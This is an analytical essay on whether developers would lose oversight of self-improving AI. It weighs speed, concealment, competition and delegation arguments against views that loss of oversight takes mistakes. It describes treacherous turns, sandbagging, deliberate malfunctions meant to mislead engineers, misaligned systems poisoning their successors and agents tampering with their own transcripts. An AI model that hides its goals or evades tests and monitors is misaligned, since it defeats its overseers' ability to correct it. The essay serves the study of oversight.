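# Whether developers would lose oversight of a self-improving AI system, and the role of error

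## What it would mean for self-improvement to become opaque

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which in turn produce better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in the 1960s, and it was a thought experiment for most of the time since. Parts of it are now daily work at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, writes most of its code, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher. This kind of work, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and analysis that go into new AI systems, is called automated AI research.

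Development is opaque if its developers cannot find out, in time to act, what changed, why it changed or what effect the change had. For example, a company that learns in June what went wrong in January, after training two more models on the same recipe, has learned it too late. Whether developers can find these things out is a separate question from whether the self-improvement works. People who expect development to become opaque disagree about the cause. Some think it would happen even if everyone at the company did their job well, and others think somebody would have to make a mistake.

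### Three forms of self-improvement

Most current AI systems have two parts, a model and what engineers call a harness or scaffold. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text or actions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the harness as everything that turns the model into an agent able to pursue a task, such as instructions, tools, stored memory and the code that determines when the agent stops.

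The oldest picture of self-improvement is a single program that edits its own code, with no such division. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that nobody runs, may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which does exist, does not require proof. *HELIX* (2026) describes it as trying out variants of an agent's code, scoring them on benchmark tests and keeping an archive of them. Even this system is less of a self-rewriting program than its name suggests, because it edits the agent's code but leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

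In harness editing, which is common today, an AI changes the instructions and tools around a fixed model. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent identifies the problem, drafts an instruction to run tests before submission, tries it on new tasks, and keeps it. The model's weights stay the same, and anyone can open the file and read the new instruction. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) emphasizes this advantage, since an auditor can go through a versioned list of prompts and tools. The same paper argues that a fixed model limits what harness edits can achieve, so unlimited improvement would need new weights or a new architecture.

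New weights come from training, and in this case AI workers help to train a successor. Some research systems train themselves on a small scale. *Harness-S* (2026) mentions models that update their own weights using rewards or training data they generate. Inside the companies, AI seems to work more like extra research staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

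This form of self-improvement currently exists only with people involved. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and writes that "we are not there yet". OpenAI said it had developed an automated "research intern" by September 2026 that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

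Pu and colleagues use a different definition. They count a system as recursively self-improving only if it also revises the mechanism that produces its revisions, and then keeps using the revised mechanism. Their coding agent would not qualify just by changing its rule for selecting which past attempts to train on. It would qualify if it replaced its procedure for changing such rules, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one rule by counting failures. A system can meet this definition even if humans approve its changes. The distinction is relevant to oversight, though it may seem academic to a company deciding whether to release a model. A reader can understand an instruction to run tests at a glance, but a change to how an agent revises its training rules shows up in behaviour only after the agent has produced new rules and another round of training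 has applied them.

In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, software scores the improvements automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. This offers only limited reassurance because, as they acknowledge, the most advanced work happens inside the companies, and outsiders see only what the companies publish about their practice.

### The development cycle and where people look at it

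Inside a company, an improvement usually starts as an idea, perhaps a different mixture of training data. Somebody writes the code and tries the idea in a small experiment. If the result is good, the company includes the change in a large training run. Staff then evaluate the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and management decides whether to release it. By then, researchers are often already using the new model to work on the next one.

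People are involved at several points in this cycle. They choose the ideas. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. People also review code. Traditionally, another engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well, and human review has become a bottleneck. People also check on experiments, often to correct their course. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over six months of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. People also still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

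Human review can become less thorough at one stage of development without doing so at the others. A manager at the release stage sees test scores and a summary, and cannot tell from them what a reviewer skipped when the code was merged. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) expects the human role to shrink to reading experimental results and AI-written reports, and trying to check that the agents are still on task.

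### Four things developers may fail to know

"Not knowing what is going on" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Developers may not know how a trained model works inside, which is already normal. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and researchers can describe only parts of how the resulting model works, much as neuroscientists can with a brain.

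Developers may not know which changes went into a model. A traceable history of those changes, called the model's provenance, requires good records but not an understanding of the model. Animal breeders kept pedigrees long before anyone knew what a gene was, and a company can likewise log every dataset, code edit and setting behind a model whose inner workings nobody can explain. Provenance can fail for mundane reasons. Pu and colleagues point out that the running system may differ from the one reviewers approved, for instance because its library of saved skills has drifted while the underlying model stayed the same.

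Even a perfect log would not show why an engineer or an agent made a change, or what the change did. A company can measure a change's effect without understanding the model's inner workings by training with and without the change and comparing the results. This is feasible for ten changes, but with ten thousand, some of which matter only in combination, a company will test only a small share. The reasons for a change are harder to establish when an AI made it, because somebody has to check the AI's explanation, which is harder without understanding the model's inner workings. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and finds the results harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

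Finally, developers may not know how fast capability is rising. Even an outsider who has never seen the training recipe can measure this, at least roughly, by giving successive models the same tests, but nobody can measure it from the recipe alone. The tests are the weak point. Current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, according to Pachocki, and as models overtake people at more tasks, it becomes harder to say exactly how capable they are.

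A company can lack an understanding of how a model works internally and still know what it changed, what the changes did and how quickly its models are improving. If that lack of understanding were enough to make development opaque, the development of every large language model would already be opaque, and there would be no question of whether self-improvement would make it so.

### Errors, accepted risks and default outcomes

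An error is a departure from what the developers intended or would have endorsed. A default outcome is one that occurs if the developers carry out their plans competently and take no special measures to prevent it.

Developers can make several kinds of error. A slip is an action that doesn't go as intended, such as entering the wrong setting. An omitted precaution is a check that the developers meant to make, or would have agreed they ought to make, but did not. A mistaken belief might be that a monitor catches nearly everything when it misses a good deal. A risk that the developers knowingly accept is not an error, though it can look like one from outside.

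Suppose an AI agent at a company edits a training recipe so that more of the practice problems are automatically graded coding tasks. Test scores go up. An automated reviewer approves the edit along with four hundred others that day, and no person reads it. Some months later, the company's new model tends to write code that passes the grader without doing the job, and nobody can say where the tendency came from. Did anyone have to make a mistake for this to happen?

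Error played a part if company policy sent every recipe change to a human reader and a misconfigured filter let this one through. It also did if staff were supposed to read a random sample of the automatic approvals each week and skipped it in a busy month. By the definition above, management made an error if it sincerely but wrongly concluded that the automated reviewer would catch such an edit, even though every employee did what the plan required. But if management knew that the reviewer missed some harmful edits, estimated that reading everything would take weeks, and accepted the risk, then nobody made a mistake, even though the recipe, the model and the company's ignorance are the same as in the other cases.

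The mistaken belief is harder to classify. A competent company can hold a false belief that no test available to it would have exposed, so losing oversight can involve an error and still be the default outcome. Anyone who counts every such belief as a mistake can say that losing oversight always takes one, but that is little reassurance, because it comes close to saying that developers who knew everything relevant would not lose oversight. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the error. If the filter had worked, a person would have read the edit, whereas if management had known the truth, it might have changed the plan or accepted the risk.

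OpenAI is a current example of accepted risk. It writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it is pursuing automated research anyway, with a commitment to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot safeguard. If the company keeps that commitment, it counts as a special measure, and the default no longer describes what would happen. Piper emphasizes that the plan itself reduces oversight, even if nobody makes a mistake, because the companies intend to hand over most of the work and there is not enough human attention to watch that many agents.

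### Takeoff

Developers' time to investigate a self-improving system depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A short takeoff is called fast and a long one slow, and an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less is called an "intelligence explosion". Investigations do not get faster just because development does. If a company needs six weeks to trace a bad tendency back to a change in training, and a new model arrives once a year, it has the answer well before the next training run. If a new model arrives every two weeks, the answer concerns a model three generations old, whose successors may have changed the training process since. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions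 can understand, monitor and interrupt, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. Record-keeping that would be adequate in a slow takeoff could therefore fail in a fast one, even if nobody made a new error, unless AI tools sped up the tracing about as much as they sped up the training.

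## Arguments that oversight would be lost by default

The oldest argument that developers would lose track of a self-improving system is that it would change too fast for them to follow. Later writers added that the system might hide what it was doing, that rivals would overtake any developer who paused to examine its system, and that companies are deliberately handing the work to AI systems. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects the idea of overnight self-improvement, or doubts that an AI would scheme, has not answered all of them.

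### Speed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the repetition that makes such self-improvement recursive is only implicit in this argument.

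The means of examining changes might speed up as well, so this argument does not yet show that oversight would be lost. Even in 1965, Good seems to have hoped that the machine would help with oversight, which would mean relying on its own account of itself. Gizmodo points out that people who quote his remark that such a machine is the last invention anyone need ever make often omit his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

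The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the growth would also be abrupt. In blog posts from 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collect in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he describes history as a series of levels. Natural selection slowly produced human brains. Brains, which have hardly changed in ten thousand years, produced science and other methods of acquiring knowledge, and these produced technology. People never used that technology to redesign the brain, but an AI that can rewrite its own code could improve the system that makes the improvements. If it finds a better algorithm for storing memories, it can switch to that algorithm and then use its better memory to search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky compares this to the compound growth an investor gets by using the interest from bonds to buy more bonds.

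Yudkowsky thinks that a closed loop of self-improvement will either die out or grow explosively. Some loops die out quickly. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, perhaps by half, and then has nothing left to gain. EURISKO, an early AI program, revised some of its own rules of thumb, used them to make a few more revisions, and then stopped making progress. For growth to continue at a pace people find comfortable, each improvement would have to make the next one harder by just the right amount, a narrow possibility he calls the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He also sees no sign that better minds are steeply harder to design. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, not a hundred times, and evolution did not need ten times as long for the step to *Homo sapiens* as for the step before it.

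This is not much evidence for so strong a conclusion. The facts about brains come from natural selection, which Yudkowsky himself says is not recursive, so they are not direct evidence of what happens once self-improvement becomes recursive. The economist Robin Hanson disputed whether recursive self-improvement was so new, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradualist view in 2018, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that everyone express their position as return-on-investment curves, so that each side could state which assumptions the historical record refutes.

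Companies mostly improve AI by training successors, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. Self-improvement that depends on such a run cannot happen overnight, although they mention possible ways round this, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. They also describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, even though AI systems now write most of the companies' code. Yudkowsky can answer that AI systems still need people to improve them, so they are not yet fully self-improving. That is a fair answer, but it means that today's systems provide no evidence for the explosion either.

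In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and thought that people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. No company can investigate anything serious in an afternoon, so people would have only the precautions they had already set up. Bostrom also considered a takeoff over several months possible, and somebody would surely notice one that slow. It is much less clear whether they could work out what had changed, and why, while they could still act, and that depends on more than the speed of the takeoff.

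This argument applies whatever the system's goals are. If a well-meaning system rebuilt itself overnight, its developers would be just as ignorant of the changes the next morning, and they could do little except ask it what it had done. The argument also doesn't strictly depend on an error, because developers might start the process knowing that it could take hours and accept the risk. It is easier to imagine that they expected it to take years, in which case their mistaken belief about its speed would be part of the reason they lost oversight.

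### Concealment

A system that hid its progress could escape oversight even if it improved slowly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes how this might happen. Researchers test a self-improving AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, and after some adjustments the test results are as good as they could be. The researchers let it out, and once it is strong enough it turns on them, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

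Suppose a system has goals that its developers would not accept, has worked out that they are watching, and can predict that they will delete or retrain it if they discover those goals. It then serves its goals best by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. A system with acceptable goals also behaves well, so developers cannot tell from the behaviour which kind of system they have. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom, who calls good behaviour in the sandbox "a convergent instrumental goal", meaning that it is useful for almost any further end.

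A system whose goals differ from its developers' has a reason to score lower on tests than it could if a jump in scores would lead them to tighten their controls. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably than good work, and hides the idea until nobody can prevent it. In another, an AI malfunctions on purpose so that the engineers who examine the failure draw a reassuring but false conclusion. They shut it down and trust the next system more, which suits the AI because it expects its successor to have similar goals. That expectation is more reasonable if AI systems are building their successors.

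Suppose developers start out thinking that their system is 80% likely to have acceptable goals, 10% likely to have bad goals and hide them clumsily, and 10% likely to have bad goals and hide them perfectly. If the system passes every test, they can rule out the clumsy case, and the probability of acceptable goals rises to about 89%. Passing more tests of the same kind does not raise it further. The argument therefore limits how confident developers can become from good behaviour, but it does not show that a well-behaved system is probably deceptive. The limit depends on how likely perfect concealment was in the first place, which the argument leaves open.

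Bostrom's version assumes that the system's goals extend beyond its current task and survive further training. An agent concerned only with finishing today's code would gain nothing by waiting, though it might still hide a shortcut it took in that code. The system must also be able to tell that it is being observed, predict what its developers would do if they saw the truth, and recognise when their reaction no longer matters. Timing is also a difficulty, because in the four-phase takeover scenario in *Superintelligence 8*, the notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, the intelligence explosion comes before the covert preparation. Developers in that scenario could see the growth and miss only the intention. To hide the growth itself, the system would have to start concealing earlier, when it was less capable and more likely to make mistakes.

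But something much simpler than a scheming AI can defeat a test. Muehlhauser retells how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, Ofria paused the simulation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. After he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent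 and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

These organisms had no plans and did not know they were being watched. Ofria deleted the programs that failed his test, which selected for programs that passed it, whether or not they had the property he cared about. Training a language model is also a kind of selection by results, so this sort of concealment may not require long-range goals. It does require a test that differs detectably from ordinary use, or one that by chance passes some systems that should fail. Repeating the inputs was a mistake that a more careful experimenter might have avoided, but the corrected test failed too. Ofria solved the problem only by using records of ancestry, a form of provenance.

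Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether developers would see clumsy attempts to evade oversight before a successful one, and Yudkowsky thought they might not. He argued that a system able to hide only 95% of what its actions meant would expect its operators to catch it and so would not act, while one sure of hiding everything would. He thought an earlier, cruder system might learn to avoid some of the things its operators disliked, and that they would congratulate themselves on how good it was.

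One incident contradicts the strict form of this prediction. According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and people found out. So some systems try to hide what they did before they are good at hiding it, and in this case the developers got a warning. The incident does not rule out systems that are better at hiding or more patient, because those would not appear in the record.

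Unlike the speed argument, the concealment argument depends on the system being misaligned, or at least on a training process that selects for a trait the developers would reject. It does not depend on a fast takeoff. Successful concealment always leaves the developers with a false belief, so the argument also depends on error if a false belief that nobody could have corrected counts as one.

### Competition

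Developers who suspected any of this could pause to investigate, but competition discourages it. People need time to understand a new model, and some rivals will not take that time. Automating AI research also offers what Chan and colleagues call "a major competitive edge". A developer that waits for human understanding must therefore either give up waiting or fall behind, and in both cases the most advanced systems end up with developers that did not wait. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. A cautious company might hurry for the sake of safety, reasoning that a leading firm that examines half of its changes is better than one that examines none.

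In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says he expects that if the operators of a dangerous system back off, somebody else will go ahead. Bostrom emphasises pressures that would exist even without a close rival. Large industries have a stake in the technology, prestigious scientists have built careers on it, and researchers who have spent most of a century trying to reach human-level AI are unlikely to stop just as they succeed. Gizmodo reports that Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who believes that has a reason to resent delay, with or without rivals.

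Waiting to understand each new model puts a company at a much greater disadvantage when development is fast. Suppose a company needs six weeks to understand each model and does not start on the next until it has finished. If a model takes a year to build, the company progresses about 10% more slowly than a rival that never waits, but if a model takes two weeks, it progresses at a quarter of the rival's speed. A company with a comfortable lead could tolerate the 10% slowdown for years, but hardly any company could survive the larger one for long unless its rivals waited too.

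Governments might require developers to slow down. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider setting conditions for continued development, including limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare tools for checking compliance with any agreement on pace. A rule that binds all the leading developers would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, but it would be a special measure rather than the default. OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop is also a special measure, but keeping it would put only OpenAI at a disadvantage.

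Competition can keep developers from restoring oversight that they have already begun to lose for some other reason, but it cannot make development opaque by itself. Carmakers have competed for a century and can still find out what is in a rival's car. Competitive pressure does not depend on an error or a misaligned system, and it exists at any speed of development, although it is much stronger in a fast takeoff.

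### Delegation

Developers may also lose oversight simply because they hand the work over to machines. Good (1959) predicted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given six years before his better-known paper, that after an intelligence explosion "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". AI companies have already started this handover, before any such explosion.

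One argument is that developers would lose oversight gradually, through steps that each make sense. An engineer lets an AI complete lines of code and reads every line. The lines are nearly always right, so the engineer lets it write whole programs and reads those more quickly. When there are too many programs to read, the company has a second AI read them all and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Later an AI chooses which experiments to run, because its choices have been good, and another AI summarises the results, because there are hundreds of them. At every step the company compares the new arrangement with the previous one, finds it faster and about as reliable, and adopts it. Nobody has occasion to compare the last arrangement with the first, in which a person read everything.

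Piper's essay states most directly where this leads. She cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold over six months. She expects people to be left with the job of reading AI-written reports, each of which soon arrives before they have finished the last one. According to the reports, two years of work took two weeks. But that figure also comes from a summary by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust, so the person in charge no longer has an independent way to judge the pace of the work or its details.

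Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies employ thousands of human researchers. If there were a thousand AI researchers for each human one, and the humans did nothing but check their work for eight hours a day, each human would have about 29 seconds to check one AI researcher's work from that day.

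Piper infers that reduced human oversight is a necessary result of the companies' plan. The companies say that they are delegating development, but they could delegate a task and still be able to find out how it was done. The head of a large hospital does not watch the operations, but can learn what went wrong in one by calling on people who have independent knowledge of surgery, were not involved, and can be judged for competence and honesty in ordinary ways. A company whose AI systems do the research would have to investigate them with other AI systems, probably closely related ones. Piper's argument therefore depends on a further premise, that developers cannot yet trust AI systems to do the checking. Chan and colleagues support this premise, writing that reliable oversight by AI is still an unsolved problem and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. They also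 allow that AI could speed up safety research, which might eventually make the premise false.

In their account, people who withdraw from the work lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. Finding problems depends partly on luck. An engineer investigating why a training run crashed may happen to see that the automatic grader gives full marks for empty answers, even though no one had asked for the grader to be checked. If an agent fixes the crash instead, it may not notice the grader's error, or may notice it and not mention it.

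Lost expertise is harder to replace, because better records do not restore it. Someone who has not trained a model for several years could read a complete and accurate log of every change and fail to notice that one of them was odd. New employees are at a greater disadvantage, because they have never done the work that would have taught them which changes are normal.

Chan and colleagues warn that without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A system that writes the training problems, builds the graders and helps design the safety tests has many chances to pass on its own tendencies. If the company then uses the successor to review the earlier system's work, the reviewer may share the fault it is supposed to find. Misalignment would make this situation dangerous, but it would be opaque even without misalignment, because people would know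 just as little about the work of a thousand perfectly honest researchers if they had 29 seconds for each.

Delegating more than one can check is an error if managers approved each step but would have objected to the combined result had they seen it. The outcome then departs from what they would have endorsed, even though no single decision was wrong. If Piper is right that the outcome is the plan, it is not an error in this sense, because the managers have considered the combined result and want it. There is some evidence that people at the companies understand the risk, since Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote a published warning about it with Chan. Their co-authorship does not establish what either company has decided, but it would be odd to say that they overlooked the risk.

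A slow takeoff weakens this argument less than the other three. If the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman research took fifteen years, people would have time to notice it, a company that paused for six weeks would lose little ground, and a deceptive system would have to keep up the pretence through years of tests and many successors. But a thousand AI researchers per human would still leave 29 seconds for each, because that ratio depends on computing power and running costs rather than on how quickly the systems improve. The loss of expertise might even be worse. The people who trained models by hand would still be working at the company after a six-month takeoff, but after fifteen years many would have retired, and their replacements would have learned the job by reading summaries. The extra years would give a company time to train people deliberately, keep some of the work in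 human hands and develop checks it had good reason to trust, but it would have to choose to do those things, and pay for them, while the agents were working well without them.

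## Arguments that it would take mistakes

Robin Hanson thinks ordinary commercial reasons would lead companies to pay for checks on their AI systems. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that the organisations that supply AI usually monitor and test it in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. A system that misbehaves mostly harms its maker and customers, so both have a reason to keep checking it. If he is right, a company that lost track of a self-improving system would have neglected checks that were in its own interest.

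### Hanson's list of conditions

In *AI Risk Again*, from March 2023, Hanson sets out what would have to happen for a takeoff to escape its owners. One small venture finds an innovation powerful enough to let it overtake the rest of the world, and nobody else obtains the innovation in the meantime. The resulting system is far more capable than people in nearly every area, can manage its enormous internal organisation, and is an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. Its goals, which matched its owners' goals in testing, end up almost entirely different. Finally, the owners' testing and monitoring fail to detect or stop the change, because the growth is too fast or the system hid its intentions beforehand.

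Hanson accepts that all this could happen, but considers most of these conditions rare in past experience. *What are reasonable AI fears*, a forum post that quotes a later passage of the Quillette essay, gives his estimate of the whole scenario's probability, which is much less than 1%. The chance that several conditions all hold can be small even if none of them is especially unlikely. If there were six, each with a 45% chance given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six would be about 0.8%.

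The conditions are less independent than they look in the list, though. If a takeoff lasted only a few days, the innovation would be easy to keep secret and the owners would have no time to detect anything, so anyone who accepts the speed has accepted much of the rest. The estimate is also for a much more specific outcome than opaque development. Developers could be unable to find out in time what had changed even if five companies shared the innovation and none of their systems had plans of its own. Only the last condition on Hanson's list matters for opaque development, and he argues against it on the grounds that owners test and monitor their systems.

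A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, writes that developers do not know what their models can do before training, during it, or for some time afterwards, and that even ordinary software, which is much easier to inspect, is full of bugs. Technology companies tend to catch faults in payments and user registration because they monitor those closely, but their monitoring elsewhere can be very patchy. This seems to me the most useful correction to Hanson's point about incentives.

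An incentive to monitor works only where the company can measure what it loses by not monitoring. For example, nobody loses money that month if a change to the training recipe makes the next model slightly less likely to admit taking a shortcut.

Hanson pointed out that a system cannot use superintelligence to hide its growth before it becomes superintelligent, so the owners' initial failure to notice that growth needs another explanation. The reply is that people training a new kind of model may not know what to look for.

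Hanson himself expects that owners will not see everything their AI systems do. When the owners of a business cannot see what its managers are doing, the managers can serve themselves at the owners' expense, and economists call what the managers gain "agency rents". Hanson expects AI systems to collect such rents too, on tasks that people cannot easily track. In *AI Risk Again* he judges that even two to four times today's level of agency rents would be tolerable, provided that each venture is only a small part of the world economy. His argument therefore relies more on competition to limit the harm from owners' ignorance than on owners always knowing what their systems are doing. But AI ventures may not be that small. As a commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* observes, three to five major suppliers dominate operating systems, browsers and search engines, and AI could go the same way.

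### Research with many participants

In the 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

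Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, no isolated project can get far ahead, and many people see some part of the progress as it happens. He also doubted that the ability to rewrite itself would give a system the wisdom to do so usefully. Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure largely to weak recursion, meaning that the team's output did not increase its own productivity quickly or strongly enough.

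Automated AI research poses a problem for Hanson's argument that neither of them discussed in these exchanges. A company that runs a very large number of AI researchers has a community of builders and users on its own computers, where the thousands of small insights could accumulate while hardly any humans saw them.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI development as a collection of separate tasks, such as proposing designs, preparing data, training and testing, which developers can automate one by one with systems built for each. These systems speed up the development of better ones, so the improvement is recursive, but no single system improves itself. People can inspect the results passed from one task to the next and decide what to build with them. Development would become opaque only if developers stopped inspecting those results or merged the tasks into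 a system that left nothing to inspect.

Present-day AI companies resemble Drexler's picture much more closely than they resemble a program rewriting itself overnight. Development still has separate stages, with points where a person could inspect the work. But the companies have not built a separate specialist for every stage. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews proposed changes, so versions of the same general model do the work both before and after an inspection point between writing and reviewing. That weakens the protection Drexler expected from dividing up the work, unless a person or an unrelated system also inspects it.

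### Weaker versions first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicts that the world will have plenty of warning. In the passages he and Yudkowsky discuss, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That earlier growth, about 19% a year, would be hard to miss. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and has nearly as large an effect, so "merely very powerful" AI should come before incredibly powerful AI.

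The best-known counterexample is the human brain, which differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's but has had far greater effects. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. If he is right, developers will work with clumsy self-improving systems before capable ones, and will find out which tests fail and which records they should have kept. A company that still lost track of a capable system would have ignored those lessons.

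Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but doubts that they will help much. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago, had a precursor that almost did, but only about an hour earlier. Regulation can also keep weaker AI from having visible economic effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes up nearly all of the time. And people may respond badly even to a plain warning. Yudkowsky's example is the Covid pandemic, after which rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

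Events since then favour Christiano on the order in which systems arrive. AI that writes most of a company's code and AI that does research under supervision both came before any system that could design its successor alone. The more dramatic part of his forecast remains open, because the world economy has not yet doubled in four years. Yudkowsky's point about responses has held up better than his point about precursors, because the companies can see that AI is taking over their research and are continuing anyway.

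The more visible the warnings are, the more likely it is that developers who lost oversight knowingly accepted the risk rather than being ignorant of it. Accepting a known risk is not an error, which complicates the claim that losing oversight would take a mistake.

### Slow and lossy improvement

Some sceptics think that AI self-improvement is real but too inefficient to get out of control. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this case in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Explosive progress would require a closed loop in which each model produces a bigger improvement than the last and no friction builds up. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

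One source of friction is that AI agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Another is that agents are hard to use in bulk. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If only a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, the job gets faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). When 90% of the work can be divided, ten agents make the job about five times faster, and a million make it just under ten times faster.

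Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which models tackled research questions from unpublished conference submissions and the human researchers graded the results. The models could build the software for an experiment but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

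Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they would previously have risen in two. Doubling the pace of progress is far from an intelligence explosion, and a company could probably still keep track of it if pace were the only difficulty.

But the friction that Lambert describes is partly human supervision, and a company that wants to go faster has a reason to remove it. Suppose the 10% of the work that cannot be divided up consists of people choosing experiments and reviewing results. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to ten times. If the company cuts the human share to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times. In this example, human oversight causes the slowness that is supposed to protect it, so reducing the oversight would also reduce that protection.

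Inefficient research also leaves more experiments to review. Lambert expects loss and repetition to increase as a company adds agents, so a modest improvement might come from ten thousand experiments, most of which produced nothing useful. Someone trying to work out why the new model behaves differently would have to find the few that mattered. Slow progress gives them more time to investigate, but this search would use up some of it.

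### Records and readers

The most practical argument is that it is hard to lose track of a large training run. A run that takes months occupies expensive computers, and somebody has to approve their use. Lambert points out that research leaders decide who gets computing power, and thinks it unlikely that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to run experiments from start to finish on their own. A run would normally leave behind the approval, the version of the code, the settings, saved copies of the model and a very large bill. A company that had all this and still did not know what it had trained would have neglected information it already had.

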